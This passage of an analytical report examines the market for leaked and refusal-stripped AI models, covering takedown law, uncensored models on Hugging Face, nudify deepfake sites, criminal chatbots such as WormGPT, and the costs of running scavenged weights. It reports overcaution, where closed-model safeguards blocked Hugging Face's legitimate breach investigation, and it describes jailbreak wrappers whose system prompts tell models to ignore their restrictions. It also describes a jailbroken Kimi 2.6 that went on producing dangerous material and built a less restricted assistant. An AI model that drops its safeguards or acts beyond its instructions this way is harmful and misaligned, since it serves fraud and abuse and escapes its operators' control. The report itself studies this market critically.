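Trade-secret law can reach further. In the United States it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It covers people who use a secret they knew, or had reason to know, was obtained improperly. After the press has reported a leak, a company would struggle to claim it didn't know. Its better defence would be that the information was no longer secret, because thousands of strangers already had it. This defence doesn't excuse the original thief, but it gets stronger as a leaked file spreads, so a developer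 has a much better case against an early commercial user than a late one.

The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright law protects the work of human authors. People write the training software and choose the data, but an automated procedure computes the individual weights. A court might conclude that the weights have no human author, or it might find enough human creativity in the choices that shaped them. Copyright more clearly protects the software and documents that leak alongside a model, which may be why Anlatan's demand to GitHub focused on its copied server code.

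Developers don't need to settle this question to get files removed. Under American law, a hosting site that promptly takes down material after a copyright complaint is largely protected from liability for it, so most sites remove the material before any dispute is resolved. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if the uploader formally disputes the complaint, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. To dispute it, the law requires the uploader to give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction. A company confident of its position can do this, but an anonymous uploader would have to reveal their identity and will probably find it easier to post the file somewhere else.

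Takedowns work less well against people who alter what they copy. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, but no model weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, and that one programmer used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages to keep it available. Nobody can rewrite weights this way, but merging or further fine-tuning them has a similar effect, because it produces a new file whose origin the developer would have to prove.

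Payment companies can also cut off the income from a model without a ruling on who owns it. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban made the models less profitable for Civitai, but people could still get them free.

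These pressures mainly affect registered companies. A developer can serve a lawsuit at a company's address, and a court can order payment from its bank account. The company also depends on a cloud provider, a payment processor and perhaps investors, any of whom might drop it. Its larger customers may want a written promise that it has the right to sell its product, which it can't honestly give for stolen weights. Even if it would win a copyright case, fighting one could cost more than an old model would ever earn.

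An anonymous seller who takes cryptocurrency and rents servers under a false name avoids most of this. The developer must first identify the seller, who may live somewhere its lawyers can't easily reach or have no money to pay damages. *Runaway LLaMA* observed after Meta's leak that conscientious researchers obey the rules while bad actors use the weights anyway. An anonymous seller can't advertise on mainstream sites or reassure a cautious customer. But for someone already risking prison for fraud, a possible copyright claim adds very little risk.

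## Who makes money from models with their safeguards removed?

Anonymous sellers of model access need to offer something that customers can't get from ChatGPT, and a model that doesn't refuse requests is an obvious candidate. Developers train most models to refuse requests they consider harmful, but people who hold a model's weights can train or edit those refusals out to produce an uncensored model.

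The change is permanent for that copy because it alters the weights, which produced the refusals. The developer can't correct the copy or see how people use it, as it could if the model ran on its own servers. Commercial services also run separate filters on questions and answers, and a copy of the weights doesn't include those filters.

The word "uncensored" is slightly misleading, because many models described this way still refuse unsafe requests fairly often. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj studied more than 8,000 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to a summary by the security company 10a Labs.

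### Supply and downloads

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models edited to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News. A few months later, the usual search term for these models returned more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

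Much of this growth came after the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool in late 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that the number of original uncensored models published on Hugging Face rose from about 89 a month before the release to about 338 a month after it. Removing refusals used to take some expertise, but the Financial Times did it to one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' republished version of its article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

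Weidmann told the Financial Times that, by his own count, people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. 10a Labs' data suggest that people had made about 800 original models with the tool by early March. Weidmann's count runs to May and may include copies, so the two model counts don't necessarily conflict.

Most of the available uncensored models are copies of others. By early March 2026, 10a Labs had found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions of them, which other users had made mostly so that the models would run on ordinary computers. These numbers are approximate because an AI model sorted the listings and no human checked a sample of its answers.

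Thirteen million downloads may overstate the number of users, because one person may try several versions of a model and repeated automated downloads count too. Downloads can also understate use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. They don't show what anyone did with the model or whether anyone paid. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but most models probably had far fewer. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads.

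### The people who make them

Most people who make uncensored models don't seem to be running a business. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one model. They give the files away, although some may receive donations.

A mostly separate group compresses and re-uploads other people's models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, few of them uncensored. Another takes requests from the public. Hugging Face no longer hosts the third account or its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says further copies remain elsewhere. As with LLaMA, volunteers do work that a profit-seeking operator would otherwise have to pay for.

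10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Few of the applications look like successful products. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each.

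### Hosting and role-play

Venice.ai is the clearest example of a legitimate company earning money from uncensored models. It sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It commissioned a well-known maker of uncensored models to produce an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice reports that this version refuses only 2.2% of the requests in its test. According to 10a Labs, Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for one intended for role-play. Venice also sells access to a model made with Weidmann's tool.

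These prices are low. At $0.20 per million input tokens, Venice has to process five billion of them to bring in $1,000, though it also charges for output. It can't easily raise the price, because volunteers have published 73 repackaged versions of the model it commissioned. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model's 24 billion parameters take up 12 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming GPU. As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, customers are mainly paying for convenience. Some of them build their own services on top, including at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT.

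The best data on how people use open-weight models come from OpenRouter, the marketplace that still offers WizardLM-2. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. About 52% of open-weight tokens went to role-play, in which the user and the model act out a story or the model plays a character, and 15–20% went to programming, the second-largest use.

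The researchers received only category labels, not the conversations themselves. OpenRouter produced the labels by running a Google classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The prompts came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with something to hide were probably less likely to agree, and a conversation can turn sexual long after its first 1,000 characters.

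Across open-weight and closed models together, the classifier labelled 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60% as role-playing games. Even if the true adult share is much higher, a lot of the demand for role-play is for ordinary fiction. Closed models, which generally refuse some requests, handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models partly for their looser filters, but low prices may matter just as much.

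The ten largest developers of open-weight models accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in about thirteen months. If 52% of those tokens were role-play and customers paid the median price across categories, $0.73 per million tokens, hosts took in roughly $13 million from role-play. The true figure was probably lower, because role-play cost no more than the median, and the money was split among dozens of hosts.

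This leaves out companies that run models on their own servers and the fees users pay to companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. An app that buys tokens at these prices and sells a monthly subscription may well earn more than the host. Its customers are paying for a character they like, and a model that seldom refuses is only part of that.

### Sexual deepfakes

"Nudify" services are the most lucrative use with a published estimate, and one of the most harmful. They take a photograph of a real person, usually a woman, and produce a fake nude or pornographic image without the person's consent. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were a minor.

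"Nudify" services typically build on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). ISD found 181 websites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though someone who visited several sites may be counted more than once.

Most nudify sites offer a few free images and then charge $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional image, or $9.99 to $19.99 a month. The price per image is roughly two to nine times what Replicate charges for a run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The sites may use newer models or several steps per image, but judging by their prices, they probably have a healthy profit margin, which the hosts of uncensored text models don't seem to have. Mainstream hosts don't openly compete for these customers, most of whom probably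 can't set up an image model themselves.

The publication Indicator made what it believed was the first estimate of the nudifier industry's turnover. Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand in 2025 for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, and gathered further data on them from third-party platforms. Wired reported the result as up to $36 million a year. The true figure could be quite different, because the estimate isn't based on the sites' own financial accounts.

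ISD's later traffic figures make a total in the tens of millions of dollars a year plausible. If one visitor in 200 spent $10 each month, the 181 sites would take in about $2 million a month, or $24 million a year. That total depends on the one-in-200 rate, which is an assumption.

The operators don't keep all of this money, because they spend some of it on attracting customers. The model itself may be their smallest expense. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025. Many sites also pay commission for referrals. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes sellers promoting their sites through networks of fake social media accounts.

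Nudify sites have also found ways to get around mainstream payment companies' rules. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of the 85 sites he reviewed. Pressure from such companies might still hurt the industry, but it hadn't shut it down by October 2025, when ten of the leading sites drew over 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier.

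Some people who want these images will use whatever mainstream product lets them. Users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress or otherwise alter women in photographs. ISD found more than 428,000 posts requesting changes to women's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. In January, Grok's developer, xAI, limited access to paying users and then added safeguards. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. xAI could restrict Grok because it controlled the servers, but nobody can restrict every copy of an open-weight image model, which gives operators a good reason to hold the weights.

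### The case for uncensored models

Refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help instead. CBS News doesn't describe those models as uncensored, so the incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model with fewer restrictions, but not that they need one with none.

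Other legitimate users include security researchers and police forces that want to simulate a terrorist attack. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Weidmann's argument is more political. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that a very small group of companies decides what they may say. He fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

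Critics reply that removing refusals also helps people who couldn't get around them before. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards is now much easier for the average person. In tests by the newspaper and the safety company Alice, altered models answered questions about chemical and biological weapons, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries most that altered models will encourage users. He described them cheerfully praising a user's idea of building a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

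Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the companies' letter. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this position, but several signatories profit from open models.

The defenders' argument is strongest for people a developer could identify and approve in advance. Developers of closed models could give them less restricted versions without publishing the weights, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. This wouldn't satisfy Weidmann, who objects to companies choosing who gets access. It also wouldn't undo the harm to people in deepfakes, who gain nothing from the uses these arguments defend.

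### Why disobedience is a different product

People want models that don't refuse requests, but they don't seem willing to pay much for that alone. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Anyone selling leaked or abandoned weights as models that will answer anything would therefore be competing with free, up-to-date ones. The deepfake sites charge more because they sell a finished image to people who can't or won't run the software.

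All these customers also want the model to do as they ask. Removing refusals gives them more control, because a model that refuses is following its developer's rules instead of their requests. But a rogue model won't necessarily obey a new operator any better than it obeyed its developer. It might write phishing emails and still ignore a spending limit, or it might refuse to write them at all.

A model with fewer restrictions can do things the user didn't ask for. The security company Mindgard tricked Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, into dropping its restrictions without altering its weights. CBS News reports that the model then kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard had told it to "abandon all caution", so it may have been following that instruction rather than pursuing an aim of its own. A customer who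 wanted one scam email might not care which it was, but the operator would, because they are paying for the GPUs.

Someone who downloads an uncensored model wants it to answer requests with fewer refusals, and a model with aims of its own could refuse requests that conflict with them. Download figures for uncensored models are therefore weak evidence of demand for rogue ones.

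## What do criminal chatbot services sell, and how much do they earn?

A criminal chatbot service sells access to a language model and markets it for fraud, malware or other crime. Customers usually find the service on a hacking forum, pay in cryptocurrency, and use it through a website or a bot on the messaging app Telegram. Anyone who wanted to sell illegal access to leaked or withdrawn weights would probably do it through a service like this. Researchers have examined about a dozen of these services and haven't reported finding such weights in any of them. Most ran on commercial models or free open-weight ones, and some sellers took the money and delivered nothing.

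### WormGPT's first run

The best-known service, WormGPT, lasted about six weeks. Simonovich (2025) writes in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* that its seller, who called himself Last, reportedly started work in February 2023 and announced the project on Hack Forums in March. Sales began in late June. He charged €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and about €5,000 for a private installation.

He told a prospective buyer that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, the free model that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan, and that he had trained it further on data about malware. His word is the only evidence for either claim. If they are true, he needed very little hardware, because GPT-J's six billion parameters take up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which can fit on one gaming GPU.

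Last had to advertise to find customers, and his forum account made him easy to identify. On 8 August 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs named him on Krebs on Security (2023) as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Hack Forums lets users look up a member's earlier nicknames, and one of Last's led to social media accounts in Morais's name. In an interview, Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid so far, that he had done only 30 to 35% of the work himself, and that he wasn't doing it for the money.

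He also said that, apart from its large dataset, WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions. He had begun to add restrictions on subjects including ransomware and financial crime, because he wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. The seller of a later service, Xanthorox, also publicly forbids using it for malware or phishing, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Meanwhile, Last was still telling forum members that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

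WormGPT closed on the day Krebs published his article, and its makers blamed the publicity.

### Fourteen services in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The team, from Indiana University Bloomington, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for terms related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings posted between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a criminal chatbot, and these covered 14 services from 11 sellers.

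The team also found 198 public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Anyone can publish a chatbot on these sites by adding instructions to an existing model. The team counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries at the same malicious request. People used the ones on FlowGPT an average of about 10,600 times each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site. The paid services therefore already faced plenty of competition from public chatbots.

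Most of the 14 services charged by the month, from about $65 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT charged one-time fees of $10 and $150, and DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50 messages. The cheapest, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts that cost ten of Hack Forums' own tokens each. Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive service cost half as much as Charybdis, a worm on sale for $399. But the worm is finished malware, while a chatbot's customer still has to get the chatbot to produce working code.

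The researchers had difficulty obtaining the products. They got two as free samples and bought seven. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, but never received it. Other buyers of WormGPT and FraudGPT made the same complaint. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell to them.

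The team then tried to find out which model each product used by reading its source code, monitoring its network traffic or checking the page that hosted it. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models, davinci-003 and davinci-002, although both were claimed to run on an uncensored model (Lin, 2024). According to its chat page, DarkGPT used davinci-003. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of an OpenAI model next to the words "jailbreak=gpt-evil". FreedomGPT was the only product that appeared to use an uncensored open-weight model, a modified version of Llama 2.

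So most of these products were wrappers. The seller's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see) to each customer's message. For a criminal service, the system prompt usually includes a jailbreak. The software sends everything to a company such as OpenAI and passes back the answer. The seller pays that company for the tokens and needs no GPUs or weights. In the team's tests, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at writing malicious code that ran and got past a widely used malware scanner. But that ability came from the underlying model, and the seller couldn't control how long that model would be available.

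WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI retired davinci-002 and davinci-003. Anyone who had paid $150 for WolfGPT was left with code that called a retired model. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites closed. By March, four of the nine products still worked.

OpenAI's scheduled retirement shut down three criminal services without the company having to find or sue the sellers, and it may not have known about the services when it set the date. A seller who holds the weights doesn't face this risk, which is a reason to prefer weights to a wrapper. It isn't a reason to prefer leaked or abandoned weights, because a downloaded copy of a free open-weight model is just as permanent.

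### What WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues also traced payments to WormGPT, the only criminal chatbot whose income anyone has documented through payment records. They found one bitcoin address and one ether address that the service used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these addresses received 84 payments, which they valued at $28,325, or about $16,000 a month.

That valuation appears to be wrong. The bitcoin address received 0.2414 bitcoin, which the paper values at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin was trading at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer. The other address received 2.41 ether, which the paper values at $1,542, or about $640 per ether, but ether was trading at roughly $1,550 to $1,900. Each dollar figure is close to the price of a single coin of that currency in mid-October 2023, just after the team stopped collecting listings. The most likely explanation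 is that someone recorded the price of one coin instead of the value of the payments.

At that summer's prices, the payments were worth about $10,000 to $12,000 in total. That total fits WormGPT's subscription fees much better than the paper's valuation does. The 57 ether payments average $66 to $80 each, about the price of a month's subscription. Under the paper's valuation, they would average $27, less than half the price of the cheapest subscription.

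It also isn't clear who received all this money, or whether every customer got anything for it. Payments continued for five weeks after Morais closed WormGPT, and websites selling it were still open in June 2024. Some of the money may have gone to an imitator, or to a seller who had stopped delivering. But Morais may also have taken payments through other channels. If each of his 200 customers bought one month, he and his partners would have received €12,000 to €20,000, so his account is roughly consistent with the corrected total.

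### The market after WormGPT

The day after WormGPT closed, a seller on the same forums advertised Evil-GPT as the best alternative, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026). Other imitators followed, but buyers soon posted complaints next to the advertisements that many of them gave the same refusals as ChatGPT. WormGPT got similar reviews, and one buyer quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT".

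Several unrelated sellers have since used the WormGPT name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of their products, both Telegram bots. A forum user called xzin0vich announced one in October 2024, and its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. A user called keanu announced the other in February 2025. An Inc. Russia article on this research gives $100 a month or $200 for lifetime access as example prices.

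Simonovich used jailbreaks to extract the bots' instructions. Output from Keanu's bot named xAI's Grok as the underlying model, and Simonovich concluded that the bot was a wrapper with a system prompt telling Grok to ignore its restrictions. The instructions for xzin0vich's bot mentioned Mixtral, Mistral's open-weight model. The bot's output also included technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as the use of two "experts", or specialised blocks of weights, for each token.

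A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, because models sometimes misidentify themselves and these two had instructions to play a role. The mention of Mixtral in the seller's own instructions is more convincing, but it doesn't show whether xzin0vich ran a copy of the weights or paid a hosting company for access. Simonovich thought the seller had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material, while SOCRadar describes both products as ordinary models with a jailbreak prompt.

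Another version, WormGPT 4, went on sale around 27 September 2025. The sellers won't say which model they use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports prices of $50 for a month, $175 for a year and $220 for lifetime access. Lifetime access costs less than five monthly payments, which suggests that the sellers would rather have the money now than count on customers staying or the service surviving.

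WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. If they had all paid for a month, the sellers would have received about $28,500, but joining the channel was free, and many subscribers may have been onlookers or security researchers. WormGPT 4 also competes with KawaiiGPT, a free tool that Unit 42 could usually install from GitHub in under five minutes. KawaiiGPT's creator claims it has more than 500 registered users.

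By 2026, prices varied widely. In January, the security company Group-IB reported at least three sellers who charged $30 to $200 a month and had more than 1,000 users, according to *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE, another security company, told the newspaper that standard subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month, premium ones $200 to $350, and the most expensive up to $1,000. He said that the main customers are beginners who don't want to bypass a model's restrictions or run a model themselves, and that a seller's "own model" is usually a modified open-weight one.

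Advertising has grown as well. The security company Red Security analysed more than 700,000 forum advertisements posted between October 2025 and October 2026. CNews' *Red Security* (2026) reports that the number offering ready-made AI services tripled in a year, and that these now make up 34% of the posts about AI-assisted attacks and fraud. WormGPT was the most advertised criminal chatbot. Red Security argues that this supply must reflect demand, but posting an advertisement costs very little, so one seller can post dozens, and a fraudster with no product can post as many as an honest seller.

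### Inside a leaked service

The most revealing evidence of what customers get is one service's leaked source code. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the code for a report they announced in December 2026. The newspaper Vedomosti identifies the service as WormGPT and its model as Mistral-7B. Mistral released that model in September 2023, after Morais had closed the original WormGPT, so this must be a later service with the same name.

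Mistral-7B is a small open-weight model that anyone can download free and run on a laptop. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026), the service's system prompt was an instruction to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. Presumably the software looked up relevant passages and added them to the prompt, a common way to make a weak model sound better informed. The seller had also advertised automatic scanning for vulnerable network ports and viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but neither feature existed.

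More than 4,000 people had registered accounts, and about 200 of them, roughly one in twenty, had paid. This ratio is the best available guide to how much the other user counts may overstate paying customers, but it comes from a single service. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the 200 were all paying at the same time or had accumulated over months.

It doesn't give the service's income either. Positive Technologies and ITMO found that sellers of such services charged $60 to $700 for access. If each of the 200 customers had paid once, the seller would have taken in $12,000 to $140,000, though few beginners are likely to choose the most expensive plan. At Skulkin's standard prices, 200 simultaneous subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month.

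These customers could have used the same model for free. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the security company Solar, suggested to Vedomosti that some of them don't know free models exist. He also doubts that someone who bought a hacking tool would go to the police to get their money back. A seller can therefore charge for a weak model and invented features with little risk of being reported. This gives sellers less reason to scavenge a better model for beginners, since it would cost more to run and many beginners may not be able to tell the difference.

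### Own weights, wrappers and frauds

The table sorts the services by what researchers found behind them. The 2023 WormGPT appears twice because Morais described a working product, while Lin and colleagues paid a website offering it and received nothing.

| What lies behind it | Service | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own weights, by the seller's account | WormGPT, 2023 (GPT-J) | Morais's interview with Krebs on Security |
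| Open-weight model, on the seller's machines or a host's | Later WormGPT service (Mistral-7B) | Leaked source code, according to Ведомости |
| Open-weight model, on the seller's machines or a host's | xzin0vich's WormGPT (Mixtral) | Instructions and answers that Simonovich extracted |
| Open-weight model, on the seller's machines or a host's | FreedomGPT (modified Llama 2) | Download link that Lin and colleagues followed |
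| Wrapper | BadGPT, XXXGPT, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT (OpenAI models) | Source code, network traffic and hosting pages that Lin and colleagues examined |
| Wrapper | keanu's WormGPT (Grok) | The bot's answers to Simonovich |
| Probably a wrapper | DarkGPT, EscapeGPT (OpenAI models) | Clues that Lin and colleagues found |
| Unknown | WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT | Tests by Unit 42, which didn't identify the models |
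| Apparent fraud: payment taken, no access given | FraudGPT, BLACKHATGPT, a WormGPT website in 2023 | Purchases by Lin and colleagues |

Morais said his WormGPT ran on GPT-J, which anyone could download for free. KawaiiGPT's creator presents it as a custom-built model, but Unit 42 didn't establish whether that is true.

Security companies produced most of the research after 2023, and they earn more when their customers are worried. Unit 42 describes WormGPT 4 as sophisticated AI that has become a readily available product, and in the same article invites readers to buy a security assessment. The article's main example is a script that encrypts the PDF files on a Windows computer, and Unit 42 calls the script rudimentary in a caption. Simonovich also recommends several Cato products in his article. The companies' technical findings may well be right, but their general statements about how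 dangerous the market is deserve more caution.

Positive Technologies also sells security products, but its finding about the leaked service makes the threat look smaller, so it is less likely to be a sales pitch. SOCRadar's account of its test purchase is believable for the same reason. SOCRadar bought access to a WormGPT product with cryptocurrency and received it within about an hour. The bot wrote a working fake Google login page, ransomware that hardly worked, and a program for recording keystrokes that SOCRadar says anyone could easily find online.

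The largest customer figure is also the least reliable. In February 2026, someone on BreachForums claimed to have published the user database of wormgpt.ai, with details of more than 19,000 users. The website has no verifiable connection to Morais. SOCRadar reports the claim, but nobody appears to have verified it. People who post stolen data have reasons to exaggerate, and they sometimes recycle older leaks. Even if the database is genuine, most of the users in it may never have paid. If wormgpt.ai's users paid at the same rate as users of the leaked service, about 950 of them would be customers.

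### Selling access and committing crimes

The documented income from selling access is small. WormGPT's traced payments total about $10,000 to $12,000 over eight weeks, or $28,325 in the unlikely case that the original valuation is right. By Group-IB's figures, sellers would share between $30,000 and $200,000 a month if all 1,000 users paid every month, but the leaked service suggests that many registered users pay nothing. A successful seller might still make a good living, particularly in a country with low wages, and a private seller with a few rich customers could earn much more without researchers noticing.

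Nudify sites seem to earn far more than criminal chatbot services, partly because they sell a finished picture. A WormGPT subscriber gets a draft of a phishing email, and still has to find victims, persuade them, collect the money and avoid being caught.

For the same reason, subscription income is a poor measure of how much someone could earn by committing crimes with a model. Suppose a fraudster pays $50 for a month's access and uses it to trick one company into paying a false invoice for $20,000. The fraudster receives 400 times as much as the seller, and none of that money appears in the seller's accounts. Another subscriber might send thousands of emails and earn nothing, but would add the same $50 to the seller's income.

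Forum listings also leave out the criminals who could gain the most from a powerful model. Someone who could use one to break into companies would have little reason to rent it for $50 a month to beginners, who would attract attention and compete for the same victims.

Sellers have started to offer products that automate a large part of an attack. In Red Security's data, these made up 12% of the advertisements for ready-made services. In July 2026, sellers began advertising JadePuffer, ransomware that uses an AI agent to explore a victim's network, steal passwords and encrypt the data. Model quality matters much more for these products than for a chatbot that retells public articles, because a weak model would fail partway through the attack and the customer would notice.

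## When does it pay to run scavenged weights?

Someone who runs scavenged weights pays nothing for training but still has to pay for hardware, do the work and risk arrest. Even if that is worthwhile, they might earn more with a different model. This report uses its own simplified formula to account for both points. The formula is not an established economic model, but it helps show what would have to be true for scavenging to pay.

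### The profit condition

Let R be the operator's monthly revenue, C the cost of hardware and labour, F the expected cost of punishment, and L the expected loss from the model's own misbehaviour. The monthly profit is:

R − C − F − L

Running the scavenged weights makes sense only if this sum is above zero and above the same sum for the best alternative.

F and L are expected monthly losses, each calculated by multiplying the chance of an event by what it would cost. If an operator has a 1% chance of arrest each month, and arrest would cost $500,000 in seized money and lost earnings, then F is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 a month. A 2% monthly chance that the model wrecks something worth $100,000 adds $2,000 a month to L. The examples in this section set L to zero, which assumes the scavenged model behaves as well as any other, so they overstate the profit from running a rogue model.

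Only the differences between the scavenged model and the best alternative affect which is the better choice. Suppose the alternative is a free open-weight model of the same size. It needs the same hardware and roughly the same work, so C cancels out. The scavenged model then has to bring in enough extra revenue to make up for any extra risk of punishment or misbehaviour. If customers can't tell the two models apart, there is no extra revenue, and even a small extra risk makes the scavenged model the worse choice.

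The formula fits the cases on record fairly well. Companies that host WizardLM-2 already have GPUs and can point to a permissive licence, so C and F are both close to zero and a few customers are enough to make hosting profitable. A company that wanted to sell access to the leaked LLaMA risked a lawsuit, and within five months it could use Llama 2 with Meta's permission.

### Selling access to a large model

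A scavenged model with one trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models, would fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Seven H100s, common data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold the weights. Servers usually come with eight, which leaves 140 gigabytes for users' working data.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. Renting eight for a month, or about 730 hours, would cost 8 × $3.92 × 730, or about $22,900. At $3 an hour, it would cost about $17,500. The table applies Sarı's other prices to the same model and includes a small gaming GPU for comparison.

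| Hardware | Total memory | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, on demand | 640 GB | $3.92 | $22,900 |
| Eight H100s, reserved in advance | 640 GB | $3.26 | $19,000 |
| Four H200s, on demand | 564 GB | $4.61 | $13,500 |
| Eight H100s from Lium, a cheap provider | 640 GB | $1.79 | $10,500 |
| One RTX 4090 (gaming GPU) | 24 GB | $0.48 | $350 |

Both criminal chatbot services with a reported number of paying customers had about 200. If each subscriber paid $50 a month, 200 would bring in $10,000. Eight H100s at the median price cost $22,900 a month, so the seller would lose $12,900 a month before counting labour or risk. To cover the hardware, the seller would need 458 subscribers at $50 a month, or 200 at about $115.

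Some sellers already charge more than $115 for premium plans, and customers might well pay that much if the model were clearly better than anything else on the market. But most buyers of these subscriptions are beginners, and many have paid for a small free model without noticing.

Cheap hardware could also change the result. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Four at the lowest price would cost about $6,100 a month, leaving $3,900 of the subscription money to pay for the seller's time. But Sarı warns that these listings cover different configurations and some may be out of stock. Four H200s would also leave only 64 gigabytes for working data, so fewer customers could use the model at once.

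The number of subscribers matters more than any of these factors. A rented server costs the same however many people use it, so each extra subscriber is almost pure profit until the server is full. If one server could handle 1,000 subscribers and the seller could find that many, the subscribers would pay a total of $50,000 and the hardware would cost $22,900. Nobody has documented a criminal chatbot service with 1,000 paying customers, and a seller who advertised widely enough to attract that many would be easier for the police to find.

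### Selling access to a small model

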